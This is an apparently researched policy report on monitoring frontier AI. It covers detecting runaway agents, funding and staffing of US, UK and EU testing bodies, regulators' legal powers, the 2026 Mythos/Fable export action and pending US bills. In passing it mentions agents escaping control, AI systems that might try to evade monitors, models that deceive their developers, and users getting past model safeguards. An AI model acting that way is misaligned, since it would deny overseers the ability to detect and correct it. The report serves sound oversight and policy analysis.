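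Cloud providers could also share warnings about suspicious customers, as financial firms share signs of fraud. Bollinger and colleagues think providers are unlikely to share data voluntarily and that only regulation will widen access in the long run, but they expect a legal mandate to fail in the current political climate. They therefore recommend starting with incentives for voluntary sharing. They also suggest that Britain find out whether it could analyse, in anonymous and aggregated form, the records that internet providers already keep for a year.

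Aggregation protects privacy and works well for statistics, but it is much less suitable for finding a runaway agent, because totals would not reveal one customer among millions. Finding the agent would mean examining individual accounts, where prompts often contain medical details, business plans and other private information. A government could reasonably collect usage statistics routinely but require a specific suspicion, and perhaps a judge's approval, before anyone looked at a particular account.

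### A monitoring body outside government

Bollinger and colleagues propose an international body to bring these sources together. It would monitor capable AI agents in real use and warn others when something looked wrong, but it wouldn't regulate companies or respond to emergencies. Governments, universities, charities and individual analysts would all contribute. Language models would sort the material, people would interpret it, and bodies such as UK AISI would help obtain data that companies don't publish. The new body would be modelled partly on the International Atomic Energy Agency's system for collecting public information on nuclear programmes.

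Bollinger and colleagues estimate that the body would need about $50 million for its first two to three years, mostly from philanthropic foundations. Foundations can act quickly and don't have to win elections, and money from outside the industry would leave the body freer to criticise AI companies. But foundations are not accountable to anyone outside, can change their priorities at short notice, and have their own views about which AI risks matter. Most of those already interested in AI safety are American, and some are British. Bollinger and colleagues want to cap the share of funding from any one funder or region, which would make the body more independent but the money harder to raise. If American foundations could give no more than 30 percent, for example, the body would have to find $35 million elsewhere.

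False alarms could be a bigger problem than money. Suppose the body watches a million agents, ten of which are out of control. If it catches nine of them and wrongly flags one harmless agent in a thousand, it will raise about 1,009 alarms, and fewer than one in a hundred will be real. Officials would soon start ignoring them. Experts told Bollinger and colleagues that in cybersecurity, general searches for unusual activity have often done worse than searches for patterns identified in earlier attacks. Nobody has such patterns for runaway agents yet, because there have been no confirmed cases.

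The body would also hold sensitive information about companies and users, making it a target for spies and perhaps eventually for AI systems trying to avoid detection. Even the Observatory's public data raises a small privacy problem. The Observatory removes usernames before anyone reviews a post, but the published paper links its examples to the originals, so readers can easily identify who posted them.

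The main obstacle, which Bollinger and colleagues acknowledge, is that cloud providers and developers hold the most useful data and the body would have no power to demand it. Safety institutes could help, but their access mostly depends on companies' goodwill, and a developer that lets UK AISI test a model may not want the results sent to an international network. A smaller start would avoid much of this difficulty. Funders could extend the Observatory's collection to Reddit and other sites, where Shaffer Shane and colleagues expect to find more incidents, and governments could ask the companies that run models for one additional figure, the monthly volume of agent use.

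## Staff, money and computing power in the monitoring bodies

If its budget doesn't change, CAISSI, the American government's testing centre, will get between $20 million and $45 million over the next two to three years, less than Bollinger and colleagues want for the new monitoring body they propose. With that money, CAISSI has to test the models of five American developers and follow what China releases.

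### What the three bodies have

Congress provides the American centre with $10 million a year, and the Technology Modernization Fund, which lends federal agencies money to upgrade their computer systems, is adding another $10 million spread over two years. The loan explains why published figures for the centre differ. An Associated Press story carried by ABC News in November 2026 reports $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget, while Transformer reports about $15 million and puts British funding at almost six times that.

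The two accounts are roughly consistent about Britain. The AI Security Institute gives its budget as £66 million a year, which is about $89 million at the rate of about $1.34 to the pound that Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* uses for another British sum. That is 5.9 times $15 million and 8.9 times $10 million, so the "eighth" is closer to a ninth.

The lower American figure better shows how much the centre can plan on, because agencies usually have to repay such loans in full over five years. Egan and colleagues report that NIST, the centre's parent agency, had repaid a fifth of the loan by November 2025, and that it was unclear which account the repayment came from. If it came from the centre's own $10 million, the loan mostly moves spending from later years to earlier ones. They also think the centre may have received only about $6 million in fiscal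 year 2024.

| | CAISSI | UK AISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | $10 million a year, or about $15 million with the loan | £66 million a year (about $89 million), before the increase announced in October 2026 | About $54 million to begin operations |
| Staff | Less than a third of UK AISI's | More than 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations teams | More than 100 experts in 2025 |
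| Work besides testing models | Standards, studies of foreign models | Safety research, more than £15 million in grants | Supervising and enforcing the AI Act |

The European figures are a year old and the hardest to compare. The $54 million was a one-off sum, and staff who supervise companies' compliance with a law have less time to run tests.

In *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026), HM Treasury promises UK AISI an additional £120 million. That would raise the institute's annual budget to £106 million if spread over three years, or £90 million if spread over five. The institute also has priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion, so it doesn't have to buy all its computing power.

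There is little evidence on turnover. ABC News mentions departures from the American centre, which has also been without a permanent director for months. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House. A large agency could absorb that loss, but even the much larger centre that Egan and colleagues propose would have only five leadership posts.

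### The hiring problem

People who can test a frontier model can usually also help build one, and building pays better. Egan and colleagues compared NIST's budget request for fiscal year 2025 with a November 2025 vacancy on OpenAI's evaluation team. The best-paid AI evaluations job in the NIST request earned $164,000, while OpenAI offered $200,000 to $370,000 plus equity. The bottom of OpenAI's range was 22 percent higher than the NIST salary, and the top was more than double it.

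The true gap is probably wider, because the comparison leaves out the value of the shares. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* reports that AI companies often pay new PhD graduates twice the federal pay cap, and senior researchers five times the cap or more. Egan and colleagues put the top of the ordinary federal scale just above $190,000. On that basis, a new graduate could expect around $380,000 and a senior researcher nearly $1 million.

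Some researchers accept lower pay to work at these bodies. Paul Christiano, who once led work on aligning models at OpenAI, is the American centre's head of AI safety, and Transformer reports that many consider its technical staff among the strongest in Washington. Researchers may want to work on a problem they think matters, or to publish findings that a company would not release. But a small office that depends on such people is fragile. Partly out of hostility to Anthropic, the White House removed a former researcher at the company four days after he became the centre's director, which has probably discouraged others from Anthropic from applying.

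### How Britain pays its testers

UK AISI gets round ordinary civil service pay with an allowance. Each technical employee receives a base salary, set at roughly the level of other officials, and a "technical talent allowance" on top. Staff can spend the allowance as they like, and it arrives in the same pay packet, as the AI Security Institute explains to applicants. A job advertisement, Tech Nation's *Cyber Security researcher*, gives the full scale:

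| Level | Base salary | Allowance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £35,720 | £29,280–£39,280 | £65,000–£75,000 |
| 4 | £42,495 | £42,505–£52,505 | £85,000–£95,000 |
| 5 | £55,805 | £49,195–£59,195 | £105,000–£115,000 |
| 6 | £68,770 | £56,230–£66,230 | £125,000–£135,000 |
| 7 | £68,770 | £76,230 | £145,000 |

At the highest level, the allowance makes up more than half of total pay. The institute has since raised base salaries at the lower levels and cut the allowance by the same amount, so total pay at those levels hasn't changed.

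UK AISI became several times larger than its American counterpart because it had the money for more posts, not because it offered its best people far more. The top British package is worth about $195,000, almost exactly the maximum on the ordinary US federal pay scale. Hiring is cheaper in London than in San Francisco, which helps, but the American centre's best-paid evaluation job also paid some $26,000 less than federal rules allowed.

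Pay isn't the largest part of the British budget. A hundred technical staff on the top rate would cost £14.5 million in salaries, or 22 percent of the £66 million. The rest has to cover pensions, policy and operations staff, grants and experiments.

Security clearance rules limit Britain's scheme. The two lower grades of clearance usually require at least two years of recent residence in the UK, and the highest usually requires ten. Not every job needs clearance, but the rules exclude many foreign researchers from the most sensitive work, in a field that recruits worldwide.

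### What $59.2 million would buy

Egan and colleagues estimate that the American centre needs $59.2 million a year. They start with a salary of $190,000 and add 30 percent of that for benefits, such as insurance and retirement savings, and 50 percent of that for overheads, which brings the cost of each employee to $342,000.

| Item | Staff | Cost (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber experts | 10 | $3.4 |
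| Biology experts | 10 | $3.4 |
| Experts on Chinese Communist Party influence in models | 10 | $3.4 |
| Experts on risks from other foreign adversaries | 5 | $1.7 |
| General evaluation and AI scientists | 20 | $6.8 |
| Information security specialists | 10 | $3.4 |
| Leadership | 5 | $1.7 |
| Liaison with companies, agencies and other countries | 10 | $3.4 |
| Operations and legal staff | 10 | $3.4 |
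| Other staff | 10 | $3.4 |
| Contracts, grants, events and travel | | $20.0 |
| Computing power | | $5.0 |
| Total | 100 | $59.2 |

This would still leave the centre with a budget about two-thirds the size of UK AISI's present one. That budget would equal about 0.05 percent of the $109.1 billion that private investors put into American AI in 2024.

The division of staff reflects the Trump administration's priorities at least as much as technical needs. The centre would have equal numbers of biologists and people looking for Chinese propaganda in models. The table lists no staff for chemical or nuclear weapons, though the administration's AI plan assigns both subjects to the centre. Specialists at the Energy Department could fill some of that gap, and the ten unassigned posts might fill more.

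Congress is considering sums well below and well above this. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee approved a bill in June to write the centre into law and authorise its funding. According to Transformer, some lawmakers wanted to authorise far more than $20 million, the current ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee, but a procedural rule stopped them from exceeding it. A broader draft bill, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million. Its co-author, Representative Jay Obernolte, has said the centre probably needs close to that much every year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

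If the centre divided its money in the same proportions as Egan and colleagues do, $20 million would pay for 34 people and $1.7 million of computing power, and $100 million would pay for 169 people and $8.4 million of computing power. The $20 million and $100 million figures are only permission to spend. Congress sets the actual amount each year in a separate appropriations law. For fiscal year 2025, it failed to pass a new one and extended the previous year's funding.

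### What the estimate leaves out

Egan and colleagues finished their estimate in November 2025, when the leading model they cited had a time horizon of a little over two hours. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on METR's newer tasks, which has made testing more expensive. A test of fifty 32-hour tasks would require 3,200 hours of human work, or $320,000 at $100 an hour. Since good tests often saturate within two years, the centre would have to keep paying for new ones.

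The budget looks least adequate for computing power. Ten testers each spending $23,000 a day on agents, as OpenAI's heaviest users do, would use up the centre's $5 million in about three weeks. Few testers would need that much. A developer may also give the government free use of the model being tested, but the developer then decides how much use is enough.

More frequent releases put a similar strain on staff. If five developers each released one major model a quarter, and each test occupied five scientists for six weeks, the tests would take 600 weeks of work a year. Twenty scientists who each work 45 weeks a year can supply 900 weeks, which would leave a third of their time for writing new tests and studying Chinese models. If each developer released a model every six or seven weeks instead, the tests alone would take 1,200 weeks.

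The estimate also has no separate line for measuring how much AI is speeding up AI research, which has since become one of the main worries. UK AISI's directors wrote in their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) that companies now use AI to build their next models and that there is evidence this is accelerating development. The prime minister read that passage to Members of Parliament, and Byrne (2026) reproduces it in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. Checking such a claim takes people inside the companies. Five teams of six, the size of METR's team at Anthropic, would cost $10.3 million a year at the rate Egan and colleagues use.

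Adding those teams and raising the computing budget from $5 million to $25 million would bring the total to about $90 million. The computing figure is a guess, and the centre could save money by leaving some of this work to others. Even so, Obernolte's $100 million looks closer than $59.2 million to what the job now requires, and $20 million looks more like the budget of a single team within the centre.

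### Ways to find more people

A special pay scale is the most direct remedy. Raising the pay of the 20 AI scientists in the CNAS plan from $190,000 to $370,000, the top of OpenAI's advertised range, would cost about $6.5 million a year, including benefits and overheads. That is 11 percent of the budget, so the main obstacle is the legal cap on salaries, not the expense. Congress has already let bank regulators set their own pay outside the general federal scale. Paying a few testers twice what their managers earn would cause resentment, but losing them to the companies they test would do more damage.

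Secondments are quicker than permanent recruitment. A university, a company or another agency lends the government an expert for a year or two. UK AISI uses secondments alongside permanent jobs. But the people who know frontier models best work for the developers, which creates conflicts of interest. A secondee from OpenAI who expects to return there shouldn't judge OpenAI's models, and probably shouldn't see Anthropic's secrets either. Secondees from universities and intelligence agencies raise fewer conflicts, but they are less likely to have trained a large model. All secondees leave soon after they have learned the job.

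Federally funded research centres, which Liu proposed as independent assessors, offer a more lasting way around the pay cap because their employees aren't civil servants. Egan and colleagues count 44 such centres and suggest that the Commerce Department recruit through the one it already sponsors, a cybersecurity centre run by the nonprofit MITRE. This would avoid the delay of creating a new institution, though the centre wasn't designed to evaluate AI models in general.

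In a memo, the Federation of American Scientists proposes a new institution called the National AI Laboratory. It would do long-term research on how to measure AI models and run urgent evaluations for the Commerce Department. The smaller of two versions would have a few dozen researchers and support staff and cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. The memo compares the larger version to the Software Engineering Institute, which has about 700 staff and an annual budget of $130 million.

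That comparison understates the cost of the larger version. The Software Engineering Institute spends about $186,000 per employee on everything, including buildings and equipment. Egan and colleagues allow $342,000 per employee, assuming ordinary federal pay, and the new laboratory is supposed to pay more. At that rate, 700 people would cost $239 million a year, and a laboratory with $130 million could employ about 380.

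A new laboratory would also take about 18 months to set up. At METR's latest pace, time horizons would grow 32-fold in that time, so the people drawing up the contract couldn't know what kind of model the laboratory would first test. The Commerce Department also has to show that it has enough in-house expertise to judge the laboratory's work, so the plan can't replace a stronger CAISSI. The Federation of American Scientists accepts this and proposes that CAISSI help oversee the laboratory and exchange staff with it.

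Shared computing power would ease the weakest part of the budget. Britain already gives its testers priority on public machines, and the US Energy Department has supercomputers and an agreement with AI companies. These machines are most useful for testing open-weight models and for experiments with small models that testers train themselves. They help less with closed models, which normally run on their developers' own servers. To test a closed model, a government would need either a testing agreement that allows heavy use of the model or a copy of the weights, which it would have to protect from foreign intelligence services.

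Sharing tools costs even less. UK AISI publishes much of its evaluation software, including the widely used package Inspect, so other testers don't have to write their own. A small agency could start with these tools and spend its money on questions that need its own experts.

The American centre could probably add staff fastest by raising pay for a few dozen posts, taking secondments from universities, and hiring through an existing research centre. A national laboratory might produce better science in the long run, but it wouldn't help with the models of 2027.

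### Letting AI do some of the work

Monitoring involves a lot of reading, and AI models can do much of it well, as the Loss of Control Observatory found with Claude. Claude scored 183,420 posts. At one minute per post, a person would have needed more than 3,000 hours, or over a year and a half of full-time work. An agency could also use models to search logs, compare a developer's new safety framework with its old one, or sort incident reports by urgency.

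Models do worse at judging research. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) asked them to choose between the two AI safety proposals in each of 92 pairs. The best model matched the experts' choice 60 percent of the time, against an estimated 77 percent for humans. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about 10 points, so the best model may have done hardly better than chance. Newer models did no better when Sarah Wang reran the test in November. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

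The test was small, with 92 pairs, and the human figure implies that experts disagree about research proposals too. But a senior official at a testing centre makes similar decisions every week, such as which dangerous ability to test for next or whether a company's argument that its model is safe is sound. METR reached a similar verdict on evaluations designed by models. For now, AI tools can save an agency a lot of junior staff time without reducing its need for the experts who are hardest to hire.

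Monitors also have to be careful whose model they use. The most capable models come from the companies under examination, and an agency that sends its questions to a developer's servers may reveal what it is looking for. A model might also miss faults that it shares with the model it is checking. Running an open-weight model on government machines keeps the agency's questions private and reduces the problem of shared faults, though the model would be somewhat less capable. An agency also shouldn't rely on a single search, since Anthropic's first AI review of its own transcripts missed a real break-in.

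### Money or authority

Some close observers of the American centre doubt that money is its main problem. Transformer points out that no law obliges anyone in the federal government or at a frontier developer to listen to the centre. A budget ten times larger probably wouldn't have given it more say in the decision to force Anthropic's models offline, or kept officials from ordering it to stop publishing its reviews.

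Britain complicates this argument. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has no regulatory powers either, yet developers and ministers both listen to it. This is partly because it is now in the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. But it also has about six times the money, and developers have a practical reason to cooperate with testers who regularly find things they missed. Because AISI has both political backing and more money, the British case can't show how much each contributed. It does show that a testing body can be useful without legal powers if it has good staff and a government that wants to hear from them.

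Legal authority would be of little use without staff. If Congress now required every developer to submit its models, the American centre would receive more than it could test properly and would have to pass some anyway. Developers could then say that the government had examined their models, which might be worse than no examination at all.

Small increases in funding won't do much. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that $20 million would let the centre continue roughly as it is, "maybe a little bit better, and a little bit more". Lack of money limits the centre's ability to find out what a model can do more than lack of authority does, because it already gets access to most leading models but has too few people to study them at length. Authority matters more than money for getting anyone to act on the findings.

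A permanent legal basis would help with both, at almost no cost. Researchers who take a pay cut of half or more will want to know that the job will still exist in two years, and Transformer expects that writing the centre into law would make it easier to attract them.

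## Legal powers to act, and proposals for a permanent regulator

Writing CAISSI into law would protect its existence but give it no power over AI companies. A monitor's legal powers could include, from mildest to most severe, asking a company for information, compelling it to hand over documents, entering its premises, testing its models, publishing the findings, ordering changes, and blocking a model's release or use. The severe powers work badly without the milder ones, because an agency that can block a model but can't demand documents must rely on whatever evidence it happens to have.

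| Power | UK AISI | CAISSI | EU AI Office and European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for information | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Compel documents | No | No | Yes |
| Enter premises | No | No | Not under the rules for general-purpose models |
| Test models | If the developer agrees | If the developer agrees | Yes, with access to source code if necessary |
| Publish | Yes | Told to pause in June 2026 | Publishes a list of models with systemic risk |
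| Order changes | No | No | Yes |
| Block a model | No | No, though its parent department can restrict exports | Yes, in the EU market |

### What Brussels can demand

Under the EU AI Act, the AI Office investigates and the Commission, of which it is part, takes the formal decisions. The Commission can demand the technical documentation that developers must keep and anything else it needs to check whether they are complying, but it must give its reasons and a deadline. If the documents aren't enough to judge compliance, or if the AI Office suspects a systemic risk, the office can evaluate the model or appoint outside experts to do so. An independent panel of scientists can prompt an investigation by sending the office a formal alert.

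If the evaluation raises a serious and well-supported concern, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that withholds documents, denies testers access or ignores such a requirement faces the same maximum fine as one that breaks the Act's other rules on general-purpose models, so a company can't lower its maximum fine by refusing to cooperate.

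Developers' duties began on August 2, 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers began a year later. Models that were on the market before the duties began have until August 2, 2027, to comply. The Commission has had its powers for only four months, which is too little time to judge how it will use them, and outsiders may not hear about its early requests for information. Its enforcement of a similar law, the Digital Services Act, suggests that fines will come slowly. It opened proceedings against the social network X in December 2023 and fined the company €120 million two years later. An AI case opened on August 2, 2026, would end in the summer of 2028 if it took as long.

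The US federal government has very few powers over AI development between voluntary testing and export restrictions. CAISI can make requests of developers and, with their permission, test their models. Its parent department, the Department of Commerce, can keep a model off the market by restricting exports.

### The withdrawal of Mythos and Fable

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the version of Mythos open to the public. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an order that disclaimed any licensing requirement for AI models. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter requiring export licences for the models, after researchers found that users could get around the models' safeguards. The department uses such letters to tell one company that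 a particular item needs a licence. They take effect immediately, without public notice, and the department had previously used this method to stop Nvidia from selling certain chips to China. Mills describes the action against Anthropic as the first time the United States applied export controls directly to a model's weights.

The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute in New York, called the result a chaotic ban on foreigners using Fable 5. American export rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreign citizen as an export even if that person lives in the United States. A company with millions of users can't easily check everyone's nationality, which is probably why Americans lost access too. Both models became available again on July 1, after 19 days.

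The Commerce Department formally made the decision, but Transformer describes it as the outcome of a struggle among people with influence over the president. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, the president's former AI adviser David Sacks and several business leaders took part. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick apparently had less influence. Wiles and Bessent later pressed the department to work with Anthropic on restoring access. Chris Fall, then head of the testing centre, was reportedly briefed on what the model could do, and his staff seem to have tested it. They were able to interpret the evidence, but they seem to have had little effect on the decision.

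Export controls gave the government a stronger legal basis for acting than the June order did. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argued that the courts would quickly stop any compulsory permit scheme under the June order, because the order relied on no statute that allows one. Congress has, however, given the executive broad authority over exports and has exempted most decisions under that authority from the usual requirements for public consultation and court review. Anthropic would therefore have had few grounds to sue apart from constitutional claims.

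Export controls are still a poor tool for overseeing AI developers. They govern what reaches foreigners, so they don't directly require a developer to fix a model or open it to testers. Officials have to bargain for those things when the company applies for a licence. If a model speeds up AI research inside the company, the controls do almost nothing except keep it away from foreign staff.

OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 followed two weeks later. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that the company complied with the government's request but said such a process should not "become the long-term default". Conner's October analysis in Lawfare concluded that the United States now had a licensing system in practice. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the free-market Foundation for American Innovation, had said much the same in June, although the foundation and Conner's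 left-leaning employer agree on little else.

Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called it an "opaque, almost vibes-based system", according to PYMNTS. He blamed a lack of preparation, since officials who had dismissed the risks had not hired the experts they needed when they changed their minds. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* similarly describes interventions in individual companies that have not produced stated rules.

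The best defence of the June action is its speed. The government responded to a specific security concern in days and reversed itself in under three weeks, whereas a regulator with elaborate procedures might not have acted at all in that time. But because the government published neither its evidence nor its standard, outsiders can't tell whether it stopped a real danger or withdrew a useful product for no good reason, and the next developer couldn't learn from the case what it had to fix.

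### CAISSI and the White House

CAISI's leadership has been unstable. The White House removed its director, Collin Burns, after four days in the job in April. His successor, Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST, CAISI's parent institute, is now also its acting director.

In November, an Associated Press story carried by ABC News reported that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to an office of the White House, citing two former government officials who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The White House didn't answer specific questions about the centre, but pointed to the president's new Super Intelligence Force and a report on AI risks he has commissioned from his science advisers.

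Critics worry that politics will influence decisions on issues such as bioweapons, and that officials will soften or withhold findings that embarrass the industry. The Associated Press compares CAISI with the federal highway safety agency, which crash-tests cars and publishes the results. Crash ratings are useful to buyers because the agency publishes the bad ones too. CAISI had stopped publishing its reviews before the new reporting arrangement became public, and by August members of Congress were asking why.

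Supporters of the arrangement think closeness to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The June episode gives them a good argument, since the people who settled Anthropic's case had access to the president and the testers mostly didn't. The British example also supports their view, since UK AISI's chief technology officer advises the prime minister.

The British example shows that a testing body can be close to the head of government and still publish. The American arrangement is informal, so nothing sets out what the White House may ask for or whether it may change a finding. A law could require the centre to brief the White House promptly and to publish its unclassified findings on a fixed schedule. A fixed term for the director would also help, but only if the courts let Congress limit the president's power to dismiss such officials. A duty to publish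 would be harder to evade, because a missed deadline would be easy to notice.

### The Great American AI Act

A U.S. Senate bill from the 2023–2024 Congress proposed a permanent regulator, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office, to oversee frontier models, advanced chips and rented computing power, but the bill did not become law.

The present proposals derive from the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft (a text circulated for comment before a bill is introduced) from June 2026. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, sponsored it. The draft would have written the testing centre into law and moved it out of NIST but kept it in the Commerce Department. The centre would have licensed independent verification organisations. Large developers would have needed a licensed auditor but could have ignored the auditor's recommendations.

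For three years, the draft would have overridden state rules "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not rules about their use, Roll Call (2026) reported. According to a document from Trahan's office, the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". Many Democrats and some conservatives objected to overriding state law. Representative Chip Roy of Texas called federal preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) considered the draft the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but worse than nothing as written because it would override the states.

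### How the July FRONTIER Act would work

Seven weeks after the draft appeared, Obernolte and Trahan introduced its core as the FRONTIER Act, with two more co-sponsors from each party (Office of Rep. Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Trahan has since revised the bill, but the July version shows in the most detail how an American regulator might operate.

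It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and sort developers into tiers. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets them out, with each tier also carrying the duties of those below it:

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report when releasing a model; report critical safety incidents |
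| Large | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an auditor every year; report catastrophic risks, including from internal use |
| Very large | Over three years, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Retain a licensed verification organisation with access to unredacted records at any time |

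A company has to meet both the revenue and the spending test to move up a tier. A developer that spent $20 billion on a model, used it only in-house and earned almost nothing would therefore stay in the bottom tier, with no duty to publish a framework or hire an auditor. It also wouldn't have to publish a report on the model, because it hadn't released it. A monitor would probably be more interested in that company than in any other, but would hear from it only after a serious incident.

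The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, lets the under secretary raise the compute threshold but not lower it. This is a weakness because developers need less compute every year to reach the same abilities, so the threshold would have to fall to keep covering models with those abilities.

The bill's definition of a critical safety incident improves on the one in California's law by counting any loss of control of a model, not only loss of control that kills or injures someone. Developers would therefore probably have had to report the Hugging Face hack and the other break-ins of 2026, though the bill doesn't define "loss of control". The bill also covers models that deceive their developers, which the earlier draft left out, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* noted.

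Verifiers would judge whether a developer has reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, which the bill defines as one where a model's expected benefits outweigh that risk. A model that would produce $200 billion in benefits and had a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion in damage would pass, because the expected damage is $10 billion. It would fail a rule that capped the chance of such a disaster at 0.1 percent. People who care most about catastrophes tend to want a cap, because the people who benefit may not be the ones harmed. The bill's test also requires an estimate of the chance of disaster, which nobody yet knows how to make well.

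Its most severe power is the emergency order, which lets the commerce secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days. A final order lasts up to 90 days, and each renewal needs a new finding. Every order must give its reasons and the conditions for lifting it. The developer can ask for a quick hearing, where the government must justify the order, and can then go to court. Breaking an order could cost $10 million per violation per day, and doing so wilfully would be a crime. A verifier that sees an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the secretary within 72 hours.

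These orders would also be the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. If the bill had been law in June, the Commerce Department might still have restricted exports of Mythos and Fable by citing another danger, such as espionage. To act against a catastrophic risk, it would have had to give written reasons and defend them at a hearing. One provisional order could have covered the entire 19-day withdrawal.

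The bill gives little detail about the office that would carry it out. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a commentary on the online forum LessWrong, points out that the bill establishes the under secretary in a single line of its definitions. That official would have 180 days to write rules on safety frameworks, the licensing of verifiers, and which changes to a model or framework count as significant. Ordinary federal regulations take far longer, and this office would have to hire its staff first. The sponsor's summary mentions no funding for the office.

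Even so, the bill won over many who had disliked the draft. In *What They're Saying*, the Office of Rep. Trahan's collection of endorsements, Bullock called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction". He also thought it still had flaws and would be hard to pass.

### The three proposals of December 2026

By early December, Congress had three serious proposals for a frontier AI regulator. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

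| | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Sen. Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Reps. Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats) and Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
| Stage | Summary published November 19 | Announced December 3 | Outline published November 19, followed by a discussion draft |
| Who evaluates | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
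| What the government can stop | Dangerous models | Release of any advanced model it hasn't approved | Release of a model that seems unacceptably dangerous |
| Federal safety standards | None that bind | Approval required before release | Standards that every covered model must meet |
| Stronger state laws | Remain | Remain | Remain |

The revised FRONTIER Act would require the least of developers. Obernolte, the Republican co-author of the earlier version, has not signed on to this one so far, but Trahan says she is still talking to him.

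Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, formalising what the administration already does. In September, Schiff (2026) had argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* for placing "truly independent monitors" in AI companies to evaluate and report risks. He wanted the law to require this of all companies, so that oversight would not depend on which ones volunteered.

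Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. Its evaluators would test models before internal use as well as before release, which neither the June order nor California's law requires. Developers would also have to publish safety frameworks and report incidents. They would be liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, so Hugging Face could presumably have sued OpenAI over the July break-in without proving negligence.

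The draft is also the first bill to address the pace of development directly. It would let CAISSI require companies to "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development, and to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research. Limits on capability growth would be very difficult to enforce with today's measurements, though limits on inputs such as training compute would be fairly easy to check. METR's estimates of Anthropic's acceleration varied so widely that a company accused of exceeding a growth limit could probably cite a credible estimate showing that it had complied.

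The draft's biggest fault is delay. The commerce secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would wait 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in the middle of 2027, they would begin around the end of 2028, weeks before a new presidential term. Until then, the secretary would have the power to stop a model but few of the evaluators needed to identify which model to stop. Much the same gap existed in June 2026. It would be better to embed evaluators first, even with no standards to enforce.

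The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act is more modest than the SAFE AI Act, which would have CAISSI limit how far AI systems carry out the research behind their successors. The monitoring bill would direct CAISSI to track this, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, but would add no power to block anything. It responds to *Pacing the Frontier*, a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, asked the government to support work on ways to deliberately slow automated AI development.

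Any bill that hasn't passed by January 3, 2027, will lapse with the current Congress, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce their bills. Democrats will then control Congress, which improves the bills' chances, but the bills would still need either the signature of a president who prefers self-policing or enough Republican votes to override his veto.

### Commerce or another department

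All three proposals would put the regulator in the Commerce Department, for good practical reasons. The department already houses the testing centre and the bureau that controls chip exports, so a new regulator could borrow staff and knowledge from both. But Transformer reports that some lawmakers prefer another department because Commerce exists to promote economic growth. Their alternatives include the Energy Department, which has national security laboratories and supercomputers, the Pentagon and the State Department. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that Representative Ted Lieu's bipartisan bill would give the Department of Homeland Security the power to shut down a model in certain emergencies.

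The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until 1974, when Congress split it because critics no longer trusted it to police an industry it was also trying to expand. The safety half became the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. An AI regulator could likewise start within the Commerce Department and separate once it had its own staff and budget. The bill that a House committee approved in June, as reported by Roll Call, already calls for a study of whether the testing centre should move from NIST to another Commerce office or become a separate agency within the department.

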